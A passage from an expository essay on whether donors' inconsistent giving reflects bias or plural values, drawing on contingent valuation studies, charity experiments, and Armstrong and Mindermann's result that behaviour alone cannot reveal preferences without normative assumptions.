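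Carson also complained that the survey was a quick one in a shopping mall and that a few very large answers distorted the means. When he used data without the extreme answers, the amounts did respond to the number of birds. His fitted line starts at about 47 dollars and rises by about 8.50 for each percent of the flyway's birds saved. The effect is statistically clear, but saving 2 percent of the birds adds only 17 dollars to the 47 dollars that people would apparently pay for saving hardly any. He also reanalysed a small experiment in which 87 people answered the same questionnaire while thinking aloud. Without the two largest answers, the means were 54, 62 and 88 dollars, so a hundred times as many birds raised the average by about two thirds.

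Carson argued that careful surveys can generally avoid insensitivity to scope, and he counted more than 30 tests with independent samples. Later reviews are less encouraging. *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods...* (Burrows, Newman and colleagues, 2017) found that 49 percent of studies failed a scope test in 1987–2001 and 59 percent in 2001–2016, although survey methods had presumably improved. Of the 21 studies where the response to scope could be measured, nine had an elasticity below 0.1, which means that making a good ten times as large raised the amount people would pay by less than 26 percent.

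Economists still disagree about how large a response is adequate. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) argued that a statistically significant rise may still be too small, and found only three studies that made it possible to judge. They singled out one for criticism. Its researchers replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) that the criticism rested on a misreading.

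Some of the insensitivity comes from seeing only one number. Each shopper in Atlanta read about either 2,000 or 200,000 birds dying a year, so no individual contradicted himself, and few people know whether 2,000 is a lot. In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* (Habib, Hardisty and colleagues, 2024), donors who saw charitable causes side by side gave more to the one farther from its fundraising goal. When donors saw the causes separately, this preference disappeared or reversed. Fundraisers can also use unit asking, in which they first ask what a donor would give for one child and then what she would give for the whole group. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found strong support in four experiments that this raises donations. It also found that unit asking can make donors more sensitive to the number of children, though some donors may only be scaling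 up their first answer to look consistent.

If comparison removes the insensitivity, the original answer was probably a mistake by the donor's own standards. The woman might see both bird surveys and say that she would never have offered 25 dollars for 2,000 birds if she had known what 25 dollars could do elsewhere. But if she sees both and still offers the same sum because she wants the companies to clean up, more information will not change her answer.

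### One child or many

Donors are also thought to care more about an identified victim than about statistical ones. An identified victim usually comes with a face and a story, which give donors information about the victim, so Small and Loewenstein (2003) removed both in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*. In their laboratory experiment, some participants lost money and others could compensate them. People were more willing to compensate the losers if chance had already determined who would lose than if the draw was still to come. They learned nothing about the losers as people in either case, so better information about who needed help can't explain the difference.

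A donor who cares only about the size of the losses has no reason to treat the two cases differently. Another donor might also think she owes more to a person already in trouble than to whoever turns out to be unlucky. That would be a second value, and many people would defend it.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tried to reduce the discrepancy between giving to identified and statistical victims by telling people about it before they donated. People who had learned about it gave less to an identified victim but no more to statistical victims, so total giving fell. This suggests that the single child had aroused a separate concern, which the lesson weakened without replacing. If sympathy for one child were a misdirected concern for all children, the lesson should have shifted some of the money to the others.

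However, the effect may not exist, at least in donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2007 work, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and classes it as a failure. Whether the victim was identified explained 0.0 percent of the variation in giving, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3 percent, or a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. A preregistered replication of Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov's experiment, another classic, tested 2,003 Americans and also found no evidence that they would give more to a single identified victim. If people don't give more to identified victims, the finding that teaching can remove this gap is doubtful too.

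Identifying the victim still seems to affect how donors feel. The five experiments on unit asking also varied whether donors could identify the victim. Donors reliably felt stronger emotions about identified victims but did not reliably give more money. A model of how people give therefore doesn't need a second value that affects their feelings but not their choices.

### Landsburg's argument against splitting

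Suppose the woman has 100 dollars to give and sends half to CARE, which fights hunger, and half to the American Cancer Society. Landsburg (1997) argued in *Giving your all* that someone who cares about the people she helps should never do this. If she gives her first dollar to CARE, she has judged that it will do more good there. Her gift is tiny compared with CARE's budget, so it leaves the need practically unchanged, and the same judgement applies to the rest of her dollars.

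The mathematics is short. Let F(x, y) be the good that two charities do when they receive x and y dollars in total. If she adds a small gift a to the first and b to the second, the good done rises by approximately

F₁ × a + F₂ × b,

where F₁ and F₂ are the good that the next dollar does at each charity. The sum a + b is fixed at 100 dollars, so she does the most good by giving everything to the charity with the higher figure.

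*Philanthropic diversification* notes that the argument for giving to only one charity fails for very large gifts and very small charities. Suppose the value of the next dollar at a charity is inversely proportional to its total income, and the second charity does 90 percent as much good with its next dollar as the first. If the first has an income of 10 million dollars, the donor would have to give it about 1.1 million before the second became the better choice. If the first is a village library with an income of 100 dollars, she should switch after about 11. The argument may also fail for a lobbying group whose influence depends on how many members it has, since her first 5 dollars make her a member and her next 95 don't add another.

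Investors spread their money because a large loss would hurt them more than an equal gain would help. People often defend splitting their donations in the same way, saying that they don't know which charity is best and want to spread the risk. But the woman's gift makes almost no difference to the total risk that the world's hungry or sick people face. If CARE seems likely to do more good, giving half her gift to the other charity lowers the good she can expect to do. Landsburg insists that she act on her best guess, even if it is a poor one.

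Salmon objects in *On giving to charity* that Landsburg treats the giving budget as fixed. A second appeal may draw money from the woman's restaurant budget that CARE would never have received. That is a good reason not to tell her to refuse the second collector. But it doesn't explain why she sends the extra money to the second charity instead of to CARE, unless something other than the total good done has moved her.

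Landsburg argued that donors who care about the recipients concentrate their gift, while those who split it care about their own satisfaction and enjoy pointing to ten charities. Tim Harford, quoted in *Should we diversify our charitable giving?* (2006), similarly says that scattered gifts show us to be "more interested in feeling good than doing good". Splitting may also impress other people. In one experiment in *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, participants gave an average rating of 3.28 to a helper who divided his donation equally among all the organisations that had asked, and 2.24 to one who gave to only one of them.

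But caring about the recipients does not require a single scale of worth. *Scattershot and worthy causes* (2006), a philosophical blog post, objects that giving to one charity does not imply a judgement that it is worthier than another. If the woman would trade progress on hunger against progress on cancer at a fixed rate, the objection fails, because one charity still does more good per dollar on her combined scale. If she has no such rate, Landsburg's F does not exist, and neither charity is "the best" for her. She can then split her donation without error, but her values would also allow her to give everything to one charity.

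### Charity as a matter of taste

Donors often disregard how much good a charity does, even when they know. In *Impediments to Effective Altruism* (2018), Berman, Barasch and colleagues gave people easily comparable information about how effective different charities were. The information had limited influence on their choices, and they frequently picked a less effective charity because they preferred its cause. People relied on outcome figures much more when choosing a financial investment or allocating aid on behalf of an organisation. According to NYU Stern, they also used the figures when all the charities served the same cause.

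So the participants could read the figures and act on them. But in their personal giving, they chose more as people choose a holiday than as they choose a pension fund. Few people think that a traveller who loves the mountains makes a mistake if she books them despite learning that beaches have higher ratings. A donor whose father died of cancer may likewise apply two values in sequence, first choosing the cause and only then using the figures to find the charity that serves it best.

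The evidence from people acting for an organisation is limited, though, because a manager who allocates her employer's money by results may simply be doing her job. Her choices show that she understands the figures, but not that she cares about maximising the good she does with her own money.

In *Many obstacles to effective giving*, the psychologist Lucius Caviola and his colleagues point out that if donors give ineffectively because they prefer a cause that happens to be ineffective, telling them how to give effectively should not change what they do. If they give ineffectively out of ignorance, it should. Both explanations can be partly right. If 30 donors in 100 switched after reading an accurate comparison, ignorance would explain those 30, and the other 70 would need a different explanation.

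### Half for the favourite

In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, Caviola and Greene (2023) tested whether such donors care about effectiveness at all. They asked participants to name their favourite charity, then described a highly effective one, Deworm the World, which treats children for parasitic worms. Some participants had to choose between the two, while others could also split the gift equally.

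Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023) reports that only 18 percent of participants chose the effective charity when they had to pick one. When they could split their gift, the effective charity received 76 percent more. If everyone gave the same sum, its share of the money rose from 18 percent to about 32 percent. Since more than half of the participants sent it half their gift, fewer than 7 percent can have sent it everything. The option to split therefore drew people away from giving everything to either charity, including most of those who would otherwise have chosen the effective one.

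No donor with one aim of the kind Landsburg describes would strictly prefer the split. If each dollar counts the same as the last, half and half is worth exactly the average of the two extremes, so one extreme is always at least as good. To prefer the middle she needs a second aim, and at least one of the two must be partly satisfied by a modest gift. Suppose the woman's utility is

U = 14√f + e,

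where f is what her favourite charity gets and e is what the effective one gets, out of 100 dollars.

| Gift | From the favourite | From the effective charity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the favourite | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Half each | 99 | 50 | 149 |
| All to the effective charity | 0 | 100 | 100 |

With only two options, she gives everything to her favourite, and an observer would conclude that she doesn't care about effectiveness. Adding the third option reveals her second aim. She still has an exchange rate between the two charities, so in the terms used here she has two aims but not plural values. A donor with no exchange rate might also split her donation, so we can't tell from a split in this experiment whether a donor has one.

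People might also split their donations because they are drawn to a middle option, as the compromise effect shows, or because dividing equally is a familiar rule of fairness. Caviola and Greene's second study paired the favourite charity with one described as effective, as popular, or in neutral terms. All three splits were equally in the middle and equally fair, but participants found the one with the effective charity most appealing, so the effectiveness itself attracted them.

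How strongly it attracted them is less clear. Caviola and Greene state that the most effective charities do hundreds of times as much good as typical ones. If the woman came to believe that each dollar to the effective charity did ten times as much good as she had thought, her utility would be 14√f + 10e, and she should give only about 50 cents to her favourite. If she still split the money equally, her second aim would be something like "give some of it sensibly", which is as insensitive to scope as the answers about the birds. An experimenter could test this by telling different donors different multiples.

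Caviola and Greene also offered matching money that grew as donors moved more of their gift to the effective charity, which raised effective donations by a further 55 percent. About a third of donors, in the laboratory and on the website Giving Multiplier, were willing to fund such matching for other donors.

### Two purchases or one?

In *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, Yudkowsky had offered donors with two aims a different solution, which was to pursue warm glow ("fuzzies") and units of good done ("utilons") in separate acts. He argues that an act meant to provide both does neither well. His example is a lawyer who spends an hour serving at a soup kitchen when an extra hour at the office would pay for someone else to serve for longer. Yudkowsky doesn't object if the hour keeps the lawyer motivated, but he thinks the lawyer should also donate some of what he earns. Yudkowsky gets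 his own good feeling from holding doors open, or from telling strangers that the boot of their car is open.

The advice works because how good people feel about helping seems to depend so little on how much good they do. If being thanked by a stranger satisfies the woman as much as giving 50 dollars to her favourite charity, she can help a stranger and send all 100 dollars to the effective charity. We don't need a bias to explain the small, inefficient kindnesses of someone who follows the advice, since she never meant them to be efficient.

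This approach works less well if her attachment is to the charity itself. If her favourite is the hospice that nursed her mother, she wants it to stay open, and holding doors will not do that. *You have more than one goal, and that's fine*, a 2019 essay by Julia Wise, offers a better answer. Wise is a longtime organiser in effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's resources. She describes giving to a friend's fundraiser to support the friend, using the same budget as coffee with friends. She keeps a separate sum for doing the most good, and applies cost-effectiveness strictly to that. Yudkowsky sees the inefficient gift as buying a feeling, whereas Wise thinks it serves a goal worth having and asks only that donors know which goal each gift is for.

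Both can excuse donors too easily, because if every odd gift has its own goal, nobody ever gives badly. The economist Glenn Harrison made this complaint in 1992, when Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch explained answers to surveys like the one about birds as payments for "moral satisfaction". Harrison replied that he might as well call his utility "jolly", because the label put no definite restrictions on what anyone would do. Carson quotes him with approval.

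Some donors plainly make mistakes. A man who divides 100 dollars among ten cancer charities because he thinks it will save more lives has only one aim, and he is wrong about how to achieve it. If he understands Landsburg's argument, he will give all the money to one charity. Another donor may hear the same argument, keep giving to all ten, and say that he values variety. That may be true, or he may have adopted that value only after hearing the argument, to avoid admitting an error.

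Harrison's complaint does not apply when a claim about a second value rules out some behaviour. If the woman gives to the hospice for the warm feeling, she should send less on a day when a stranger has already thanked her. If she gives to keep the hospice open, the stranger's thanks should make no difference, but she should be willing to use the money for something else once she learns that another donor has secured the hospice's future.

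## Why choices alone cannot separate a bias from a value

If the woman gives less to the hospice on days when a stranger has thanked her, we can infer that she gives for the warm feeling only by assuming that she acts sensibly on whatever motive she has. She might want only to keep the hospice open, but be bad at acting on that wish when she is in a good mood. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that an agent's behaviour rules out no values at all if we assume nothing about how well it acts on them. They studied this because AI researchers hoped that machines could learn what people want by watching what they do.

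### Policies, rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by its policy, its reward and its planner. The policy is what the agent does in every situation it could face. The reward is a number for each act in each situation, measuring how much the agent wants to do that act there. (It resembles a utility function, except that the agent may fail to pick the act with the highest number.) The planner is whatever turns the reward into the policy, including the agent's skills, habits and biases. An account of the agent pairs a planner with a reward, and it fits if the planner, given that reward, produces the agent's policy.

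Suppose the woman faces only two situations. She gives at the door when she could have refused, and she crosses the street when she could have walked past the collector. Three very different accounts fit these choices.

| Account | Reward for what she does | Reward for the alternative | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect agent | 1 | 0 | takes the act with the highest reward |
| Perverse agent | −1 | 0 | takes the act with the lowest reward |
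| Indifferent agent | 0 | 0 | gives at the door and crosses the street, whatever the reward |

If she is the perfect agent, she wants only to do what she does, so her sister should leave her alone. If she is the perverse agent, she always does the worst thing available, so her sister should stop her no matter what she is doing. If she is the indifferent agent, she has no values, and it doesn't matter what her sister does. Nothing the woman does can contradict any of these readings, although nobody would believe them.

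The general proof also uses the indifferent agent. Its planner ignores the reward, so we can replace the zeros with any numbers and the account still fits the behaviour. Therefore, for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Computer scientists call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems, because they show that no method can reach a conclusion without making assumptions.

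### Why more observations do not help

The proof assumes that the observer knows the woman's whole policy, which is what she would do in every situation, including any that an experimenter might invent. Further observations would therefore give him no new information.

We can see why by counting the accounts when there are just two possible rewards, an altruist's and an egoist's. With two acts in each of two situations, there are four possible policies. A planner assigns one policy to each reward, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 planners, and pairing each planner with each reward gives 32 accounts. Once we see the woman give and cross the street, only eight accounts remain, four with the altruist's reward and four with the egoist's. If we started by giving every account the same weight, the odds between altruism and egoism are still even. With ten situations there are over a million planners, of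 which 1,024 produce the observed choices from the altruist's reward and 1,024 produce them from the egoist's.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every number in a reward doesn't change what the agent should do. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* describes another ambiguity, which remains even if the observer assumes that the agent is nearly optimal. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, an observer can assign an amount to each situation, add it to the reward for being there, and subtract the discounted amount assigned to the next situation. Over time these changes cancel, apart from a fixed sum at the start, so the observer cannot detect them with any amount of data from one environment. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing an optimal agent in enough different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity, but not the kind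 that comes from irrationality.

In physics, the choice between two theories that always make the same predictions makes no practical difference. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes invisible angels that push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No measurement could rule out the angels, and an engineer could use either theory. But two accounts of the woman that predict the same acts can still lead her sister to do opposite things.

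A helper who guesses a person's values wrongly can do her much less good than was possible. Suppose the sister can either set up a standing order to the charity or put up a sign that keeps collectors away. One of these is worth 1 to the woman and the other nothing, and her behaviour doesn't show which. If the sister tosses a coin, the expected loss is half of what is at stake, and if she favours one option it may be more. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a general theorem that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward by which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

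### Why preferring simple accounts does not help

Several theories often fit the same data, and scientists prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple a theory is by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

Suppose the simplest account that fits the woman's choices takes 1,000 characters. Running its planner on its reward gives her policy. A few more lines turn that policy into the perfect agent, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for everything else. If those lines take 50 characters, the perfect agent takes at most 1,050. Similar lines produce the perverse and indifferent agents, so all three absurd accounts are nearly as short as the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this remains true if the measure of simplicity also counts running time.

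The sensible account loses to the absurd ones only if it is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but have not proved it. They argue that a sensible account has to include the strength of each bias, and even explain why an irrelevant number affects bids for chocolate more than bids for wine. It also has to define what counts as rational, which people disagree about across cultures and sometimes change their minds about. They add that nobody has found a simple method for inferring values from behaviour, despite thousands of years of trying.

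A critic could object that a sensible account may be long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If people act as they do because of their wants and biases, the shortest program for their behaviour may well compute it from those wants and biases. The absurd accounts would have to contain that program, so they would be slightly longer. The lack of a recipe doesn't prove much either. Physicists haven't finished looking for the laws of nature, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide in physics.

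Even if the critic is right, simplicity does little to distinguish a bias from a value. One program could model the woman as wanting to help, with a line in the planner that gives her a biased habit of avoiding requests. Another could drop that line and add one to the reward, so that she dislikes being asked. The two programs produce the same behaviour and are about equally long. Any small difference in length probably depends more on the programming language than on anything about the woman.

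Simplicity might also favour the account that the woman only wants people to think her generous, though her sister would find it insulting. That one motive explains the gift, the detour and the remark to her friend without any bias. Some readers will take the account's simplicity as evidence that it is true. Anyone who still thinks she cares about the people the charity helps is relying on something other than simplicity.

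### The chocolate auction

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives an example with more believable accounts. A buyer bids for chocolate in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Her best bid is normally what the bar is worth to her. She values a milk chocolate bar at 40 euros and a dark one at 30. Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions either 60 or 0 at random, and her bid moves 10 euros towards that number.

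A bidder who names a price near a number she has just heard may be showing anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Or she may enjoy naming a price near that number, and get 10 euros' worth of pleasure from moving her bid by 10 euros.

| Bar | Number mentioned | Bid if she is anchored | Bid if she enjoys matching the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 60 | 50 | 50 |
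| Milk | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Dark | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Dark | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The pleasure is just large enough to justify these bids. If she bids 10 euros too much or too little, she can lose at most 10 euros, either by overpaying or by missing a bargain.

Whether a friend should limit a buyer's bid depends on which account is right. Suppose the auctioneer mentions 60 before selling a milk bar, and the second-highest bid is 45. The buyer bids 50 and pays 45 for a bar she values at 40. If she is anchored, she has lost 5 euros, and a friend who held her bid down to 40 would have prevented the loss. If she enjoys matching the number, and that enjoyment is worth 10 euros to her, she has gained 40 + 10 − 45 = 5 euros' worth, and the friend would have deprived her of that gain.

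We can't even tell from her bids which chocolate she prefers. The auctioneer calls the milk bar "sweet" and the dark bar "sour". Suppose she values the dark bar at 40 euros and the milk bar at 30, but the word "sweet" adds 10 euros to her bid and "sour" takes 10 off. She would then bid as in the table. The words might have no effect, bias her bids, or change how much she enjoys the chocolate. Combining these three possibilities with the two explanations of the numbers gives six accounts of the same bids.

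*Reference Points as Information* (Dean, Enke and colleagues, 2026) suggests another explanation. It models people who are unsure how much they value something but can tell whether it is better or worse than a reference point. The comparison gives them information about their own values. A buyer like this would neither enjoy matching the number nor be making a mistake, given how little she knows about what she wants.

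An experimenter could let the buyer choose the number. If she enjoys matching it, she should ask for 0, so that she can get that pleasure from naming a low price. If she knows she is prone to anchoring, she should ask for a number equal to her own valuation, so that it can't mislead her. If she asks for 40 before bidding on the milk bar, a defender of the pleasure account can reply that she also enjoys stating her true valuation whenever someone invites her to pick a number. Armstrong points out that this reply looks contrived only because we already assume a good deal about people, for instance that they want money and are fairly efficient at getting it. With those assumptions, the experiment is informative.

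### Three accounts of the woman

A policy includes what an agent says, so the woman's remark to her friend is one more act to explain. Each of these accounts explains the remark, along with the gift and the detour.

| | Altruist with a self-serving bias | Egoist who yields to pressure | Agent with two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | the good her money does | her own money and comfort | both, with no fixed exchange rate |
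| Planner | does the most good, except that she neglects others when her own money is at stake | serves herself, except that she does what the person in front of her expects | acts on whichever value the setting brings to mind |
| She gives 20 dollars | the bias kept her from giving 50 | she gave in to the collector | generosity prevailed at the door |
| She crosses the street | the bias again | she escaped in time | self-interest prevailed |
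| She wishes she had given more | talking costs nothing, so the bias is absent | she said what her friend wanted to hear | generosity came to mind again |
| What her sister should do | set up a standing order for 50 dollars | put up a sign that keeps collectors away | keep both options open and let her decide |

Watching her for longer won't show which explanation is right. If she sends 50 dollars by post next month, she could be an altruist who was free of her bias that day, an egoist who felt pressured by the letter, or someone with conflicting values whose generous value came to mind when she read the letter.

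The agent with two values goes slightly beyond Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, which gives each agent one reward, but their proof still applies because a planner can ignore two rewards as easily as one. Ambrus and Rozen found a similar freedom in models with an unlimited number of selves. Here a single reward is enough because the planner is unrestricted.

The sister can't choose between the three accounts by how well they predict, because all three predict the same behaviour. She may already be able to predict the woman perfectly well, and she ascribes values to the woman to know what to help her with. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this purpose with that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires to predict what it will do.

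To choose between them, she needs a normative assumption about which of the woman's acts were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share many such assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

The most common normative assumption is that people mostly do what is good for them. Economists and machine-learning researchers both use it, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how the two fields infer preferences from sequences of choices. In one example, economists estimated what Danish drivers wanted from their cars under a very high tax on new ones, and then calculated that most people would be better off with a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol. Records of what drivers bought can support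 this claim about their welfare only if we assume that their purchases reflected what they wanted.

In the machine-learning version, agents make random mistakes but are more likely to choose better options. Under "Boltzmann rationality", the probability of an act is proportional to the exponential of its value, so how often an agent does something reveals how strongly it prefers it. If the woman crosses the street on three days out of four, crossing is worth more to her than walking past by ln 3, or about 1.1, in units that depend on how noisy her choices are.

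The method also turns a steady bias into a strong value. If the woman crosses on 99 days out of 100 because of a self-serving habit, the estimate rises to ln 99, or about 4.6. The sister would conclude that the woman badly wants to avoid collectors, and would put up the sign.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer about an agent that is still finding out what it likes, such as a woman who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, he can identify her best option well enough by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. But no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of her preferences. Once she watches only thrillers, her choices no longer show whether she prefers comedies to westerns.

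Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can recover how much she values each kind of film compared with the others if he assumes that she becomes Boltzmann-rational as she learns. She will still occasionally watch a comedy or a western, and how often she watches each reveals how much she likes it. This stronger assumption about her mistakes lets him learn more about her values, but his conclusions are wrong if her lapses aren't random.

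### Assuming or learning the bias

Before 2020, several researchers had written programs that assumed a specific bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, and inferred an agent's values from its behaviour. When the observer knows the bias, the agent's mistakes can even make its values easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards of different sizes lie close to a hole. A rational agent stays away whatever the rewards are worth to it, so an observer cannot tell which it prefers. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

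An observer who assumes the wrong bias can badly misjudge what a person values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If the observer assumes that people underestimate how long tasks take, he infers that the student wanted to finish on time. If he assumes hyperbolic discounting, he may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. In both cases, the normative assumption is that a particular pattern, of a particular strength, is a mistake. If the woman's sister assumed a self-serving bias or a weakness for social pressure, she would be assuming the answer she was trying to infer.

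Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They simulated 12 kinds of agent moving around small grids. These included optimal, short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted agents, each with and without random noise. They used a neural network to model how the agents planned and to infer their values. They then measured how much of the maximum reward someone would get by acting on the inferred values.

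| What the method assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| The agent plans as it does in tasks where its goals are known | 89.5% |
| The agent is close to optimal, with its biases learned from data | 86.4% |
| The agent plans the same way in every task, and nothing more | 2.6% |

The last row is close to what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without known goals or an assumption of competence, the network matched the agents' behaviour, but its guesses about their values were almost worthless. The other rows suggest that a modest assumption can be enough, at least for simulated agents with one bias each. But the network's inaccuracy cancelled much of the gain. For an optimal agent, an exact model of its planning achieved 98 percent of the reward, compared with 87 percent for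 the network trained on known goals.

Learning from tasks with known goals relies on two normative assumptions. The first is that the observer is right about the goal. This can be hard to know, since a father who loses at chess to his small daughter may be playing badly or may be letting her win. The second is that the agent has the same biases in other tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. This assumption is likely to fail for the woman. Her sister could watch her divide an employer's donation between two charities, with instructions to do the most good. But Exley and Kessler found that people largely stopped making convenient mistakes when they had no selfish reason to make them. If the woman's bias is self-serving, she might show no sign of it in the one task where her sister knows the goal.

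*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem from an agent's rewards to its beliefs about the world, and examines which acts remain possible given what an observer can't know about those beliefs. The woman may have crossed the street because she believed the collector was a fraud. Her detour would then reveal neither a self-serving bias nor a dislike of being asked.

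### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently. She holds a strong hand and has to decide whether to call or fold. If she wants money, she should call when she thinks she will win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she should call when she thinks she will lose. She calls. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to please Bob and expect to lose because he seems confident. Evidence other than her choice can help separate these explanations.

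Both explanations fit Alice's call, but they involve different steps leading to it. One version of Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. To use this evidence, an observer must know which part of her decision procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob's behaviour, and this is much harder to work out in a brain than in a short program.

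*Anchoring vs Taste* applies the idea to a person assessing a chocolate bar. In its model, information about taste affects the assessment through a particular step, while an irrelevant detail affects it without passing through that step. The model therefore classes taste as a preference and anchoring as a bias. An agent with the two routes swapped could make the same choices, but its taste would be classed as a bias and its anchoring as a preference. This classification rests on the normative assumption that one route carries what the agent cares about and the other only interferes with its judgement.

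The sister might believe what the woman told her friend, but she would have to assume that the remark was sincere and that the woman's calm opinion counts for more than her conduct. Or she could rely on what most people would say. *Three anchorings* describes three things that change what people will pay for chocolate: a number they have just heard, a rude seller and the taste. Its author expects nearly everyone to call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of taste a preference, but to disagree about the rude seller. An AI system that learned to draw these distinctions as people do could start to infer their values.

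This approach assumes that widely shared judgements about mistakes are correct, and it helps least where people disagree. The woman's case is like the rude seller's. The collector's presence changes how much she gives without changing how much good the money does. Some people would say that he distorts her choice, and others would say that a request from someone standing in front of her is itself a reason to give.

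## Evidence that can separate bias, changed preferences and plural values

Choices alone are consistent with any set of values, so distinguishing bias, changed preferences and plural values requires both other evidence and a normative assumption. Some assumptions are easier to accept than others. Researchers have asked participants to reconsider their choices, removed participants' own interests from the decision, studied how people decide, and proposed asking people about their values one at a time. Each method relies on a different assumption, so each goes wrong in different cases.

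### Asking people to reconsider

The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error" in reversing one of his own preferences, although in another sense a preference can't be wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) based an experiment on this idea in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six rules of rational choice, including transitivity and the condition on removals (taking away unchosen options must not change a choice). For each rule, participants could have a later choice made by the rule or make it themselves.

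About 85 percent of participants let the rule choose for them. Only about 11 percent did so for a "control" rule that prescribed the opposite, such as giving C rather than A to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Participants then chose among lotteries with prizes of up to 30 dollars. Wanting to follow a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who had asked for a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't asked for it.

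Finally, the participants saw each rule they had asked for next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. Across 468 violations, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 percent and left the inconsistency in 37 percent. They left it somewhat more often towards the end, which suggests that some were tired.

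The normative assumption is that people's second decision reveals more about what they want than their first, because they made it with more information. One advantage is that the experimenter doesn't have to decide what is rational, since participants who change their choice have judged it by a standard they picked themselves.

She might also be doing what she thinks the experimenter wants. The control rules test for this. When participants had asked for a control rule and then broke it, they changed their choices to fit it in only 20 percent of cases and dropped it in 35 percent. But Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a simpler version online with 500 people and one rule, which says that a preference between two lotteries should stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 percent of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31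 percent as well, so those revisions are very little evidence that the original choices were mistakes.

The laboratory results also differ a good deal from rule to rule.

| Rule | Violations | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on removals | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Same preference after mixing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
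| Never take a lottery with worse odds throughout | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The last rule accounts for 41 percent of all violations, so the overall figure of 47 percent depends heavily on which questions the experimenters asked. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time. The evidence that people treat violations as mistakes was robust only for transitivity and the condition on removals. For one other rule, people corrected 79 percent of their violations, but only seven violations of its opposite were available for comparison. The researchers then tested the condition on removals with 451 new participants and found the same pattern, with smaller effects. They suspect that people often fail to see how they have broken the more complicated rules, even after an explanation.

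Menu effects and circular preferences break these two rules, so the result matters for an agent with several values. It suggests that many people who switch between two options when a third appears would rather not have switched.

### When people defend the violation

A different version of the experiment suggests the opposite. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that absurd control rules make the sensible rules look better. They left out the control rules and chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the sensible ones. In this example, the columns are four possible events, and the payoffs are in euros.

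| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20 percent chance of 30 euros. The first offers a 62 percent chance of at least 9 euros and the second only 58 percent, so the first has equal or better odds at every prize level. But someone who takes the first has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing and knowing that the second would have paid 30 euros. Someone who wants to avoid that regret has a reason to take the second, and if avoiding regret is one of her values, choosing it isn't a mistake.

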